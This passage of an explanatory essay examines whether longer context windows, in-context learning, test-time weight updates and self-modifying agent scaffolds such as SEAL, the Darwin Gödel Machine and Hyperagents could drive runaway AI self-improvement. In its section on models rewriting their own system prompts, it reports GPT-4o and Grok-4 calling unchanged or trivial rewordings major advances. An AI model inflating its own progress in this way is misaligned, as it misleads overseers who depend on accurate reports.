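Long agent runs add another difficulty, because the model fills the context with its own decisions and has to deal with their results. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and setting prices to make a profit. Each decision is easy, but the model has to keep making sensible ones for a long time. Epoch reported in its 2025 essay on long contexts that models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their windows are full.

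Epoch also noted that models in long conversations can give too much weight to their earlier mistakes, which is why users prefer to start a new chat. This would be a serious weakness in the hypothetical research agent from the previous section, whose record of 2,000 experiments consists mostly of failures. With a longer window, the agent could learn from more of its failures, but more of them could also mislead it.

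### Sparse and linear attention

The most direct way to reduce the computation that long contexts require is to make fewer comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token's query with only some of the earlier keys. The simplest version uses just the most recent few thousand. DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, instead runs a quick scoring step over the whole text and then applies full attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. That is about 0.2% of a million-token context.

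The scoring step still covers every earlier token, so total computation still grows with the square of the length, though it is much smaller. The model also has to keep the whole cache, since any part of it may be needed for a later token. It can miss information that the scoring step doesn't select. This matters little if the answer is in one paragraph, but the research agent's most useful lesson, that many changes speed up early training and slow it down later, is spread over thirty or more experiments with 20,000 tokens each. Different layers can select different tokens, which helps, but the model may still miss a pattern that is only faintly visible in any one record.

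Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size block of memory, which the model updates after every token. Processing a new token then takes the same amount of computation after ten million tokens as after ten. But a fixed amount of memory can't preserve every detail of a text as it gets longer, so the model may retain the gist of an early experiment and lose the exact settings. Hybrids such as Kimi Linear keep some layers of full attention to prevent this. In those layers, the cache still grows with the length of the text and the computation with its square, so a hybrid reduces the memory and computation needed for long contexts but doesn't stop them from growing.

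### Summaries and retrieval

Other methods leave the model as it is and change what goes into the window. When a conversation with Claude approaches the limit, Anthropic's software has the model summarize the earlier messages to make room, a step developers call compaction. The conversation can then usually continue indefinitely.

The model has to select what to keep before it is clear what later work will require. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed, which a research agent needs in order to avoid similar failures. Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each summary is based on the previous one. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

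A system may also discard its reasoning. As of June 2026, Anthropic's developer service automatically removed the model's thinking after each turn to save space. Epoch estimates that thinking makes up about two thirds of the tokens in a year's work. Without it, the record of what the system did often leaves out the reasons.

Longer windows reduce the need for summaries. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* said its agent used fewer tokens overall after the customer raised the agent's context window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens. This is one testimonial in a product announcement, but the drop makes sense if the agent no longer had to look up things that a summary had left out.

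The way software manages context can greatly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with software OpenAI designed that used compaction and preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Because the software did both, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

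Retrieval keeps the full text outside the window. The software divides it into passages and loads only those most similar to the current question into the context. Claude's projects use this method for large collections of documents. Nothing is permanently lost, but the model receives only what the search returns. If the research agent's query is about a new change to the learning rate, the search will find old learning-rate experiments, but it will probably miss a failure in another part of the system that had the same underlying cause, because the two records use different words.

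The developers differ on how much retrieval is still needed. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes summaries and retrieval as useful in certain cases but recommends starting by putting everything into the window. Anthropic says that choosing what goes into the context matters just as much as the space available.

### Recursive language models

In a recursive language model, software stores the long text as a file that the model can examine by writing code. The model might look at a few samples, search for certain words, divide the file into parts and call a fresh copy of itself to read each part. It then combines the answers, and any copy can divide its own part further. "Recursive" here means only that the model calls itself, which doesn't require the model or the method to improve.

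The research agent's 2,000 records come to 40 million tokens. The model could divide them into batches of 50 records, a million tokens each, and have 40 copies of itself each search one batch for changes that sped up the first ten minutes of training but slowed it down later. The 40 separate passes would take about 20 trillion comparisons in each head of each layer, compared with about 800 trillion for a single pass over all 40 million tokens. Each copy needs to be reliable over only its own million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores suggest that this is now realistic for simple questions. At the prices Morph listed in June 2026, reading all 2,000 records would cost between $5.60 and $400.

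The agent would have to repeat that work for every new question that required reading the whole record. It also has to know what to ask. If it suspects that early speed is misleading, 40 copies can check the idea against every experiment. Without that suspicion, each copy reports what seems important in its own 50 experiments, and a pattern that becomes clear only across several hundred may never reach the copy that combines the answers. Comparing every experiment with every other is harder still, because 2,000 records form about two million pairs, and in most pairs the two records are in different batches.

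## Whether learning from the context window can replace training

Even if the research agent from the earlier example could hold all 2,000 of its experiments in context and reliably find any of them, it would still have to turn that record into judgement without any change to its weights. Premise 2 of the runaway argument is that it could. Anthropic's chief executive thinks this may be nearly true already, while his critics think a longer window doesn't provide the most important part of learning.

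### Amodei's case that current methods may be enough

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Patel that AI models already learn in two ways, which together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

One way a model learns is through training. In pre-training it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning it practices tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Training takes trillions of words, far more data than a person needs. Amodei thinks the comparison with a person is slightly unfair, because a model starts from random weights while a baby's brain already has structure from evolution. He places training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime.

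The other way is in-context learning, which he compares to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens can take a person days or weeks to read, and he says models adapt well to the text in their context window. He sees no scientific obstacle to longer windows, only the engineering problems of training models on longer texts and finding enough memory to run them.

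Amodei said he didn't know for sure that the two methods would be enough, only that they would go a large part of the way. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning, with longer context as one of several ideas, and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, estimated that a window of 15 million tokens would cover 500 days at 30,000 tokens a day. He considered that more than enough time for a model new to a job to learn how to do it. At Epoch's rate of 100,000 tokens a day, which includes the worker's thoughts, the same window would fill in 150 days. Nesov's estimate applies only to jobs done mostly in text. He argued that recall needn't be perfect, because people usually keep the skills they learned from a book a year after reading it, even if they have forgotten the words. He also thought reinforcement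 learning could teach models to make good use of such a long record. His arithmetic shows that the record would fit in the window, but not whether a model with fixed weights could turn it into skill.

### Patel's video editors

Patel offers his own video editors as a counterexample. Over several months they learn what he and his audience like, and they become much more useful. He has tried giving models easier work, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has found no way to coach them as he would an employee.

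Amodei replied that a capable enough system could read the edit history, watch the old interviews, read viewers' comments on them and question the staff. He pointed to programming, where he seldom hears the complaint that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year. A new engineer may need six months to understand the code, while the model just reads it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since in programming the context window supplied everything a person would have learned on the job.

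They disagree partly about how much of a job is recorded in a form a model can read. An edit history shows which cuts Patel accepted but seldom why, and no one may ever have put some of the reasons into words.

Patel had made the wider case two months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a company could easily train a model to do it. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a new training program for every small task of this kind. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks without a special training program. AI companies were also paying a lot to train models to use particular software, such as web browsers and Excel, and he took this as a sign that the models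 couldn't learn it on the job. Amodei disputes this, saying that such training is meant to add variety so that models will generalize to tasks they haven't practiced, as GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the internet.

At the time, Patel also used this point against the runaway argument. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. He now thinks such a researcher might, because so many results in AI research are easy to check.

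In the same essay, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He thought it would arrive in steps that rival companies would quickly copy, so the first company to make progress wouldn't get far ahead. He also expected experience to have diminishing returns. If a company put a million AI consultants to work, the first thousand would each learn a great deal, but the last few would learn very little that the others hadn't. So even a system that learned perfectly on the job might not satisfy premise 4.

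One commenter answered that agents without this ability could still speed up ordinary AI research, so that five to fifteen years of work on continual learning might take one to three. The commenter also suggested that a large group of agents could notice a skill they lacked, build practice tasks for it and retrain the model. That may well work, but the agents would be relying on training to gain a skill that the context window alone couldn't give them.

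### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries that a model fails to build new knowledge, meaning new concepts and new ways of thinking about a subject. He thinks people who propose longer windows are solving the wrong problem, because they worry instead about a model losing track of information.

Byrnes's standard examples of real learning are the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and the human brain. Each has one rule for choosing what to do now and another that permanently changes its weights (or, in the brain, the connections between neurons) so that it will do better later. Such systems can start from almost nothing and reach expert level by building on what they have already learned. They can also discover things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks notes can't replace this kind of learning,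 because an excellent notebook wouldn't give a fifteen-year-old the abilities of a 35-year-old expert, and no amount of context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

In one of his two thought experiments, Byrnes imagines sealing a real country of geniuses inside a data center for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in and no news from outside. When it is opened, we would expect to find whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't think language models with fixed weights could produce these, however long their context windows, though they might match what the geniuses did in the first minute.

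The other is a shorter version of the same test. If a model had a huge textbook in its context on a field of science quite unlike anything in its training data, could it understand the field, criticize it and take it further? Byrnes's answer is "absolutely not". If he is right, the models in the sealed data center would fail too, because over 100 years they would have to write many such textbooks and build on them.

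Behind these intuitions is an argument about imitation. Language models get most of their abilities by learning to predict what people write, so one might hope that they also learn to imitate how people learn. Byrnes asks what would happen in a simpler case:

1. A deep Q network starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout over a million updates.
2. A transformer, the type of network in a language model, watches the whole process and trains to predict each move.
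3. The transformer's weights are now frozen, and it has to play on its own, improving as the original did.

The original improved because a learning rule kept changing its weights. The transformer can't change its own weights, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. A perfect learner that could consider every possible program would find the original's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer searches only the programs a transformer can compute and ends up with the closest match. Byrnes accepts that this may be enough to imitate a few updates, but not millions. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm has learned after millions of updates is to run them. He thinks letting the model write out thousands of steps of reasoning makes no difference.

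For the same reason, he expects a model to be good at imitating a person as they are today, and as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not at reproducing the learning in between. He calls this a narrow point and doesn't conclude that language models can't lead to superintelligence.

The argument is convincing about copying a particular learning algorithm, but weaker against a system that reaches the same knowledge in another way. A model doesn't have to change as a human brain would to extend a new science, provided its written reasoning can do the job. The textbook example is meant to settle whether it can, but Byrnes offers an opinion on that question rather than a result.

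### What his critics say

One critic imagines an agent that records each new fact in a database and looks it up when needed. Over time, the database could come to hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has yet written, and the critic asks why that wouldn't count as continual learning. Byrnes replies that people can call it that if they like, but it isn't the kind he means. The critic has a point, because human science also accumulates in libraries, and it hardly matters to the runaway argument where the knowledge is kept. But the critic assumes that the model can write the thousandth textbook, which requires understanding the first 999 well enough to go beyond them. If a model that was never trained on the field has to take in each of those textbooks through its context window, Byrnes's doubt about the single textbook also applies here.

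A related reply is that agents don't need to learn permanently between the model releases companies already make, because their notes hold what is specific to the job and each new model brings a general improvement. An agent keeps short notes in its context and longer documentation in files. If it uses half of a million-token window for notes and adds 10,000 tokens a day, it fills that space in 50 days. By then, a more capable model may be available to take over the notes and condense them. This could work well for a company that wants an assistant familiar with its customers. But the loop can run only as fast as the release schedule, and the general improvement still comes from training.

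Another critic wonders whether in-context learning works well up to some limit and then runs out of capacity. If so, a system could learn what it can from the context, write training examples from it, retrain and start again. Byrnes thinks such a system would often fail to find the right ideas, whatever the context length. He adds that if the scheme did work, the training program would be doing the continual learning. That seems right, and it means he and Amodei disagree less than it appears, since Amodei also expects methods besides longer context.

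The last reply is that if continual learning could give a system real understanding, someone could freeze the system at that moment and have a fixed model with real understanding. So perhaps Byrnes's complaint is less about learning after deployment than about whether today's models understand anything deeply. This is a fair challenge to part of his case, but it doesn't explain how the frozen model would learn the next new field.

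### What models have learned from their context

Experiments can't run for 100 years, but they can test smaller versions of these claims.

Models can learn a lot from examples in a prompt. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of worked examples in one prompt. On many tasks it did better than with only a few examples, and with enough examples it could follow patterns that contradicted its training. In some cases it did about as well as with fine-tuning, which means further training on the same material.

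Google also ran something close to the textbook test, giving the same model a grammar book, a word list and some sample translations for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Seth Aycock and colleagues tested similar models with the book's example sentences separated from its explanations. They found that almost all of the improvement came from patterns the models picked up from the examples, and that the models made little use of the grammar explanations.

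An older experiment resembles Byrnes's Atari example. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded the full training histories of reinforcement learning agents, from first attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict each next action. They called the method algorithm distillation. On new tasks of the same type, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and it improved faster than the agents it had learned from. So a network with fixed weights can imitate some learning. The tasks were small, though, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room, and a system can get better at that just by remembering where it has looked. Byrnes is hesitant to take the result at face value.

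*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is a more demanding test. Experts wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that was absent from models' training data or rare in it. Some sets describe the laws and court cases of an invented country, a made-up programming language or a new product. Others contain experimental data from which the model has to work out a rule. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so the tasks do depend on learning from the context.

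With the material in their context windows, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average input was only about 10,400 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in more than half of its failures and misapplied something in more than 60% (many answers did both). Extra reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

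The models did worst on tasks where they had to find the rule themselves from experimental data, observations or simulated worlds, averaging 11.8%. The research agent needs this kind of learning to work out from thirty failed experiments that early speed is misleading.

These scores make the models look worse than they are, because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Over a third of GPT-5.1's failures also involved formatting mistakes. The models date from late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that newer ones are much better at working out unfamiliar rules, at least in simple settings.

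So Byrnes seems too pessimistic if he means that a frozen model can learn nothing really new from its context. Dou and colleagues point out that even their low scores show some learning, since a model can't solve any of these tasks without it. But they also note that only the knowledge is new, and that the model applies reasoning abilities it already has. None of these experiments has a model master one new field, build a second on top of it and then a third, which is what the sealed data center requires.

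### Updating the weights while reading

A middle route between a longer window and a new training run is for the system to read something once and write what it has learned into weights, so that it no longer needs the text. Researchers have tried several methods, all of which have to deal with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network already knows.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let the model go on training as it reads. Their method, TTT-E2E, works through a text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch, it measures how badly the model predicted the tokens and adjusts some of the weights:

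new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the error

The gradient gives the direction of weight changes that would increase the error fastest, so the model updates its weights in the opposite direction. Full attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and older tokens influence the output only through their effect on the weights.

Continuing to train an ordinary model in this way helps very little, because its original training hasn't prepared it for the updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore train the model to learn from what it reads. During the original training, it goes through the same updates on each text, and an outer loop adjusts its starting weights to make the error as low as possible once the updates are under way.

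In tests on books with models of 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It was 2.7 times as fast at that length, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports that it was 35 times as fast at 2 million tokens. The lead in accuracy came mostly from early in the text and was present before the first update, so it isn't a sign of better memory. More importantly, TTT-E2E kept up with the full-attention model while using only a short attention window.

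It did not remember details, however. The table gives the share of hidden pass-keys that each model could retrieve.

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Share of the text inside the 8,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns are almost the same. The model found the pass-key when it was in the window and almost never otherwise, and a model with the same window but no test-time training did just as well. This is to be expected, because test-time training keeps what helps to predict the rest of the text, and a random number doesn't help. NVIDIA compares test-time training to a brain and retrieval to a notepad, and expects agents to use both. A research agent with this kind of memory would lose the settings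 of an early experiment but might keep a general sense of what tends to fail. The experiments measured text prediction, so they can't confirm that an agent would keep that general sense.

To protect what the model learned in its original training, the method changes weights only in the last quarter of its layers and adds a fixed block beside each one that changes. Its main drawback is the rehearsal, which made training 3.4 times slower on short texts. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) suggests that the choice of training text also matters a great deal. Its method has the model pick out the relevant passages and train only on those. This suits a system with a definite question, but an agent that doesn't yet know what is important in its record can't choose passages so easily.

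### Models that write their own study material

Students often learn more by rewriting a lecture as notes than by rereading it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model, using a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage, lists things that follow from it and fine-tunes itself on the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Training rewards the model for the lists that lead to the best answers, so it gets better at writing material it can learn from.

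The test used short encyclopedia passages and a model with 7 billion weights.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing, which suggests that a company may gain little by simply training an agent on its own logs. The model learned much more from material that restated the passage in several ways. After practice, its own notes were slightly better than those of a much larger model.

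In a second experiment, a small model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practiced choosing settings and 0% when its weights were left unchanged. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of that size could solve them with the right settings.

When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell gradually but didn't collapse, even though they hadn't built in any protection against forgetting. Training on 200 passages together gave 43.8% accuracy, a little below the result for single passages. Trying out each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, so someone outside the loop still has to decide what the model should learn.

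In SEAL, the model improves at learning, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. Two rounds of practice were enough for its notes to overtake GPT-4.1's, but the gains shrank quickly with further rounds.

### Turning a document into an adapter

Fine-tuning takes time, even on one passage. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network to predict the result of fine-tuning. This network reads the document through the frozen language model and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in less than a second. The adapter changes a weight matrix W in the model to W + αBA, where A and B are thin matrices from the second network and α sets the strength of the change. The second network is trained on many documents until the model with the adapter answers much as the original model would with the document in its context.

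On a standard reading test, a model with 2 billion weights reached 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its context window. It also recalled a hidden number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although its window held only 8,000 and the second network was trained on texts of no more than 256. On longer texts, its recall gradually got worse.

Because the original weights never change, deleting the adapter restores the old model, and learning one document can't erase what the model knew before. But the adapter keeps only part of what is in the document, and it grows with the text, by eight rows for each 8,000 tokens in the reading tests. In this model, the tables it modifies have room for only 2,304 independent rows. A text of about 2.3 million tokens, less than a month of work at Epoch's rate, would use them up, and each new piece would then have to share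 space with older ones.

Later versions have scaled up quickly. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) made adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights, twenty times as large as any model used in earlier work they know of. With an adapter, the model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without. The documents were no longer than 4,096 tokens, and reciting a text is easier than using it. The researchers work for a company that is developing the method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports a generator that beats earlier ones at answering questions, including those that require combining several facts, but does worse than a model with the full text in its context.

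Some evidence suggests that learning in weights can work better than learning from context. Devine and colleagues cite work in which adapters made from written instructions for agents outperformed the same instructions in the prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which Google researchers had models learn Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost much of their Manchu after learning Kalamang, so forgetting is a problem for long contexts too. The models kept nearly all their Manchu when the researchers added blocks of weights that update at different speeds.

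### How this would change the runaway argument

If the middle route worked well, the argument would no longer need the strong form of premise 1, because the window would only have to hold the work done since the last update. Today's models can already take in a day's reading and thinking as text.

Byrnes's point about frozen networks would also no longer apply, since the weights would change. Nor would the formal limits on what a system can gain with fixed weights (see "When self-revision with an unchanged model must level off"). But the three methods don't yet answer his more basic question, whether thousands of updates can build on one another. TTT-E2E learns from one text at a time, SEAL loses some of what it learned earlier, and Doc-to-LoRA stores documents without connecting them to anything the model learns later.

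Premises 2 and 3 would be more closely linked, because each lesson would already be a change to the system itself. A company could copy a useful adapter to thousands of agents, or, as the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel, collect what many agents had learned in different jobs and train it into one central model. But companies run models cheaply by serving many users with the same weights, which would be harder if each user had separate weights. Mistaken lessons would also be much harder to find in the weights than in an agent's notes, which people can read and delete.

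Premise 4 would be no easier to establish. A research agent that updated its weights every night might have an experienced researcher's judgement after a hundred nights, but its progress could accelerate only if the updates also made it better at learning from the next day's experiments. TTT-E2E and SEAL both train a model to learn better, but TTT-E2E does this only during the original training, and SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds of practice.

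## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own instructions, memory and code

Most experiments on self-improvement let the system edit its scaffold but leave the model's weights unchanged. They are the most direct test of premise 3, that a system can use what it has learned to change itself.

Many of the systems score higher after their edits. Each result could show that the system got better at its task or that it got better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence. A coding agent that solves more problems than it did last month is a better product, but that isn't enough to support Premise 4, which depends on earlier gains making later ones easier.

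### How to test for a better improver

If the research agent from the earlier example gains 10 points in its first month and 20 in its second, it may have become a better researcher, or it may have reached a point where improvements were easier to find. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an extreme case in which two systems both score zero, but any improver can add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. An improver that worked on the hard system first and the easy one later would seem to have become eight times as good, even though it hadn't changed. Gains can also shrink near the top of the scale while the improver gets better.

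To test whether an improver has become better at making improvements, researchers can use a swap test. They run the original and improved versions of the improver from the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare what each produces. More data from the same run can't answer the question, because the improver and the system it improves change together. For the research agent, they could give the day-1 and day-100 versions the same unimproved training code and twenty days on the same number of chips. The code would have to be for a kind of model the agent hadn't worked on, because otherwise the day-100 version could copy the speed-ups from its notes.

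Many studies use an easier comparison, running the whole loop once with the improver free to change and once with it fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. But the systems in the two runs soon differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

### Notes that lose their detail

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a system, ACE, that keeps a "playbook" of strategies, warnings and useful code from past tasks and loads it into the context for new ones. A simple way to maintain a playbook is to have the model rewrite the whole text after each round. When the researchers tried this on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, the playbook grew to 18,282 tokens, at which point the agent was solving 66.7% of the tasks. At the next rewrite, the model cut the playbook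 to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent managed with no playbook. The researchers call this context collapse.

A larger context window would not have prevented the collapse, because the text's 18,000 tokens already fit easily in the windows of 2025. *Agentic Context Engineering* links the collapse to a wider tendency of automatic prompt-writing to drift toward short, general advice. In the research agent's notes, the lesson of thirty failed experiments might become "check early results carefully".

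ACE avoids the problem by adding and correcting separate entries and leaving the rest of the playbook as it was. The agent gets better at its tasks, and the gains last as long as the file. But ACE can't change the procedure for updating the playbook, which its designers wrote, so it can't get better at improving playbooks.

### Models that write their own instructions

In ACE, the results of real tasks show whether the notes are any good. Stroganov (2026) removed that outside check in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, letting six models edit their own system prompts (the instructions a model receives before every conversation) and decide when to stop.

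Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft and left a handover message for its next version, or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model's goal was to make itself better, in others it was to make itself happier, and in the rest it had no goal. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54. Runs were limited to 20 rounds, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101.

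| Model | Runs it chose to end | Average number of versions (range) | What its prompts became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 (1–10) | A short list of values |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 (1–7) | A short list of values, only eight words in one run |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 (6–20) | A stable text with a growing list of virtues |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 (3–20) | Long, structured instructions, up to 2,800 words |
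| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 (4–20) | Elaborate frameworks, often with a new persona each round |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 (2–20) | Much the same text, reworded every round |

The GPT-4o average includes the long run as 20 rounds, although that run never settled. Its prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, while the model described each rewording as a major advance. Grok-4 did something similar on a smaller scale, once adding "health literacy" to a list and calling the result "a genuine step forward".

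Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes from the runs in which he asked for improvement. He used the old and new prompts to generate new answers to the models' own test questions, and had the same model choose the better answer in a blind comparison. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when he reversed the order of the answers. For GPT-4o, none of 20 changes made a difference that the model could reliably detect. Grok-4's newer prompt won four comparisons and lost four, with 12 undecided. GPT-5.1 made itself worse in eight comparisons and better in three. It got worse mostly because its longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete answers.

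Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with seven wins and one loss, but most of the wins came from replacing an empty prompt with its first one. Across the five models in this check (Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available), even the first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

The models also made a basic statistical mistake. None of the 631 notes explaining their decisions mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, or reported repeating a test to check.

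The experiment used only three runs per condition, with models from 2024 and 2025. The same model wrote and judged the prompts, so the results show whether a model could tell its versions apart but don't independently measure their quality. An early stop doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that stops after two rounds may have missed something. Still, a system that keeps making changes it can't tell apart isn't improving, however long it runs. This is a problem for premise 3 wherever no outside test exists.

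### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Code is easier to check than a personality, and most of the stronger results come from programming. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on itself:

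new improver = old improver(score, old improver, language model)

The score measures how much an improver improves other programs. Using this score assumes that an improver that is good at improving ordinary programs will also be good at rewriting itself.

STOP is one of the few systems that have had a proper swap test. Zelikman and colleagues gave the original and self-improved improvers the same tasks and starting solutions. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the self-improved version did better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. So rewriting the scaffold without changing the language model can produce a better improver, but only if the model is good enough.

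### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing and borrows the idea of a branching population from evolution.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. A round then goes as follows:

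1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding problems and proposes one new feature, such as a better way to edit files.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten problems. If it does well, it gets more.
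5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the software discards it.

Keeping weaker agents sounds wasteful, but a feature that does nothing useful at first can become the basis for a good one later.

After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that the features still helped with other models, benchmarks and programming tasks.

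However, the starting agent was deliberately basic, which left many easy improvements to make. The SWE-bench agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had already reported a score of 49% for that model in 2024, using a simple scaffold written by its engineers. The loop seems to have matched competent human design on this benchmark without going far beyond it. That is impressive for a system that wrote its own tools, but it gives little indication of how much further the loop could improve.

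Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine got better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task and its agents became better coders. The full system outperformed a control run in which the original agent made all the modifications. This result fits their argument, but it isn't a swap test, because it compares a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run.

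Some evidence also contradicts the assumption that a better coder is a better improver. Ren and colleagues describe a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. Its creators found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to the quality of the agents it produces.

The system also could not change how it chose parent agents, managed the archive or tested new agents, and the model's weights never changed. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies its updates as joint work by the agent and a separate "teacher" that supplies the diagnosis.

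### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The argument that getting better at coding makes an agent better at improving itself applies only when the agent's task is coding. An agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at rewriting its own software. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let their system edit the part of itself that makes the improvements.

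A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including the meta agent's own code. At the start, the meta agent receives little more than the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The rest of the loop resembles that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of branching versions and does not retrain the language model.

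Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on coding, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots and grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. On Polyglot its gains were about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though nobody had designed it for coding. On paper review and robotics it did significantly better than the older system. The meta agents also built themselves a persistent memory and a way to track performance.

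The most interesting result is that hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics were still good at producing agents for a different task, grading mathematics. This suggests that they had learned something general about making improvements.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count this as a swap test, because the task agent moved to the new subject together with the meta agent, and either could have produced the benefit. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents*, dated after their October cut-off, reports an experiment that separated the two agents and found that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. That is fairly good evidence of a better improver, though its creators have so far tested it in only a few areas.

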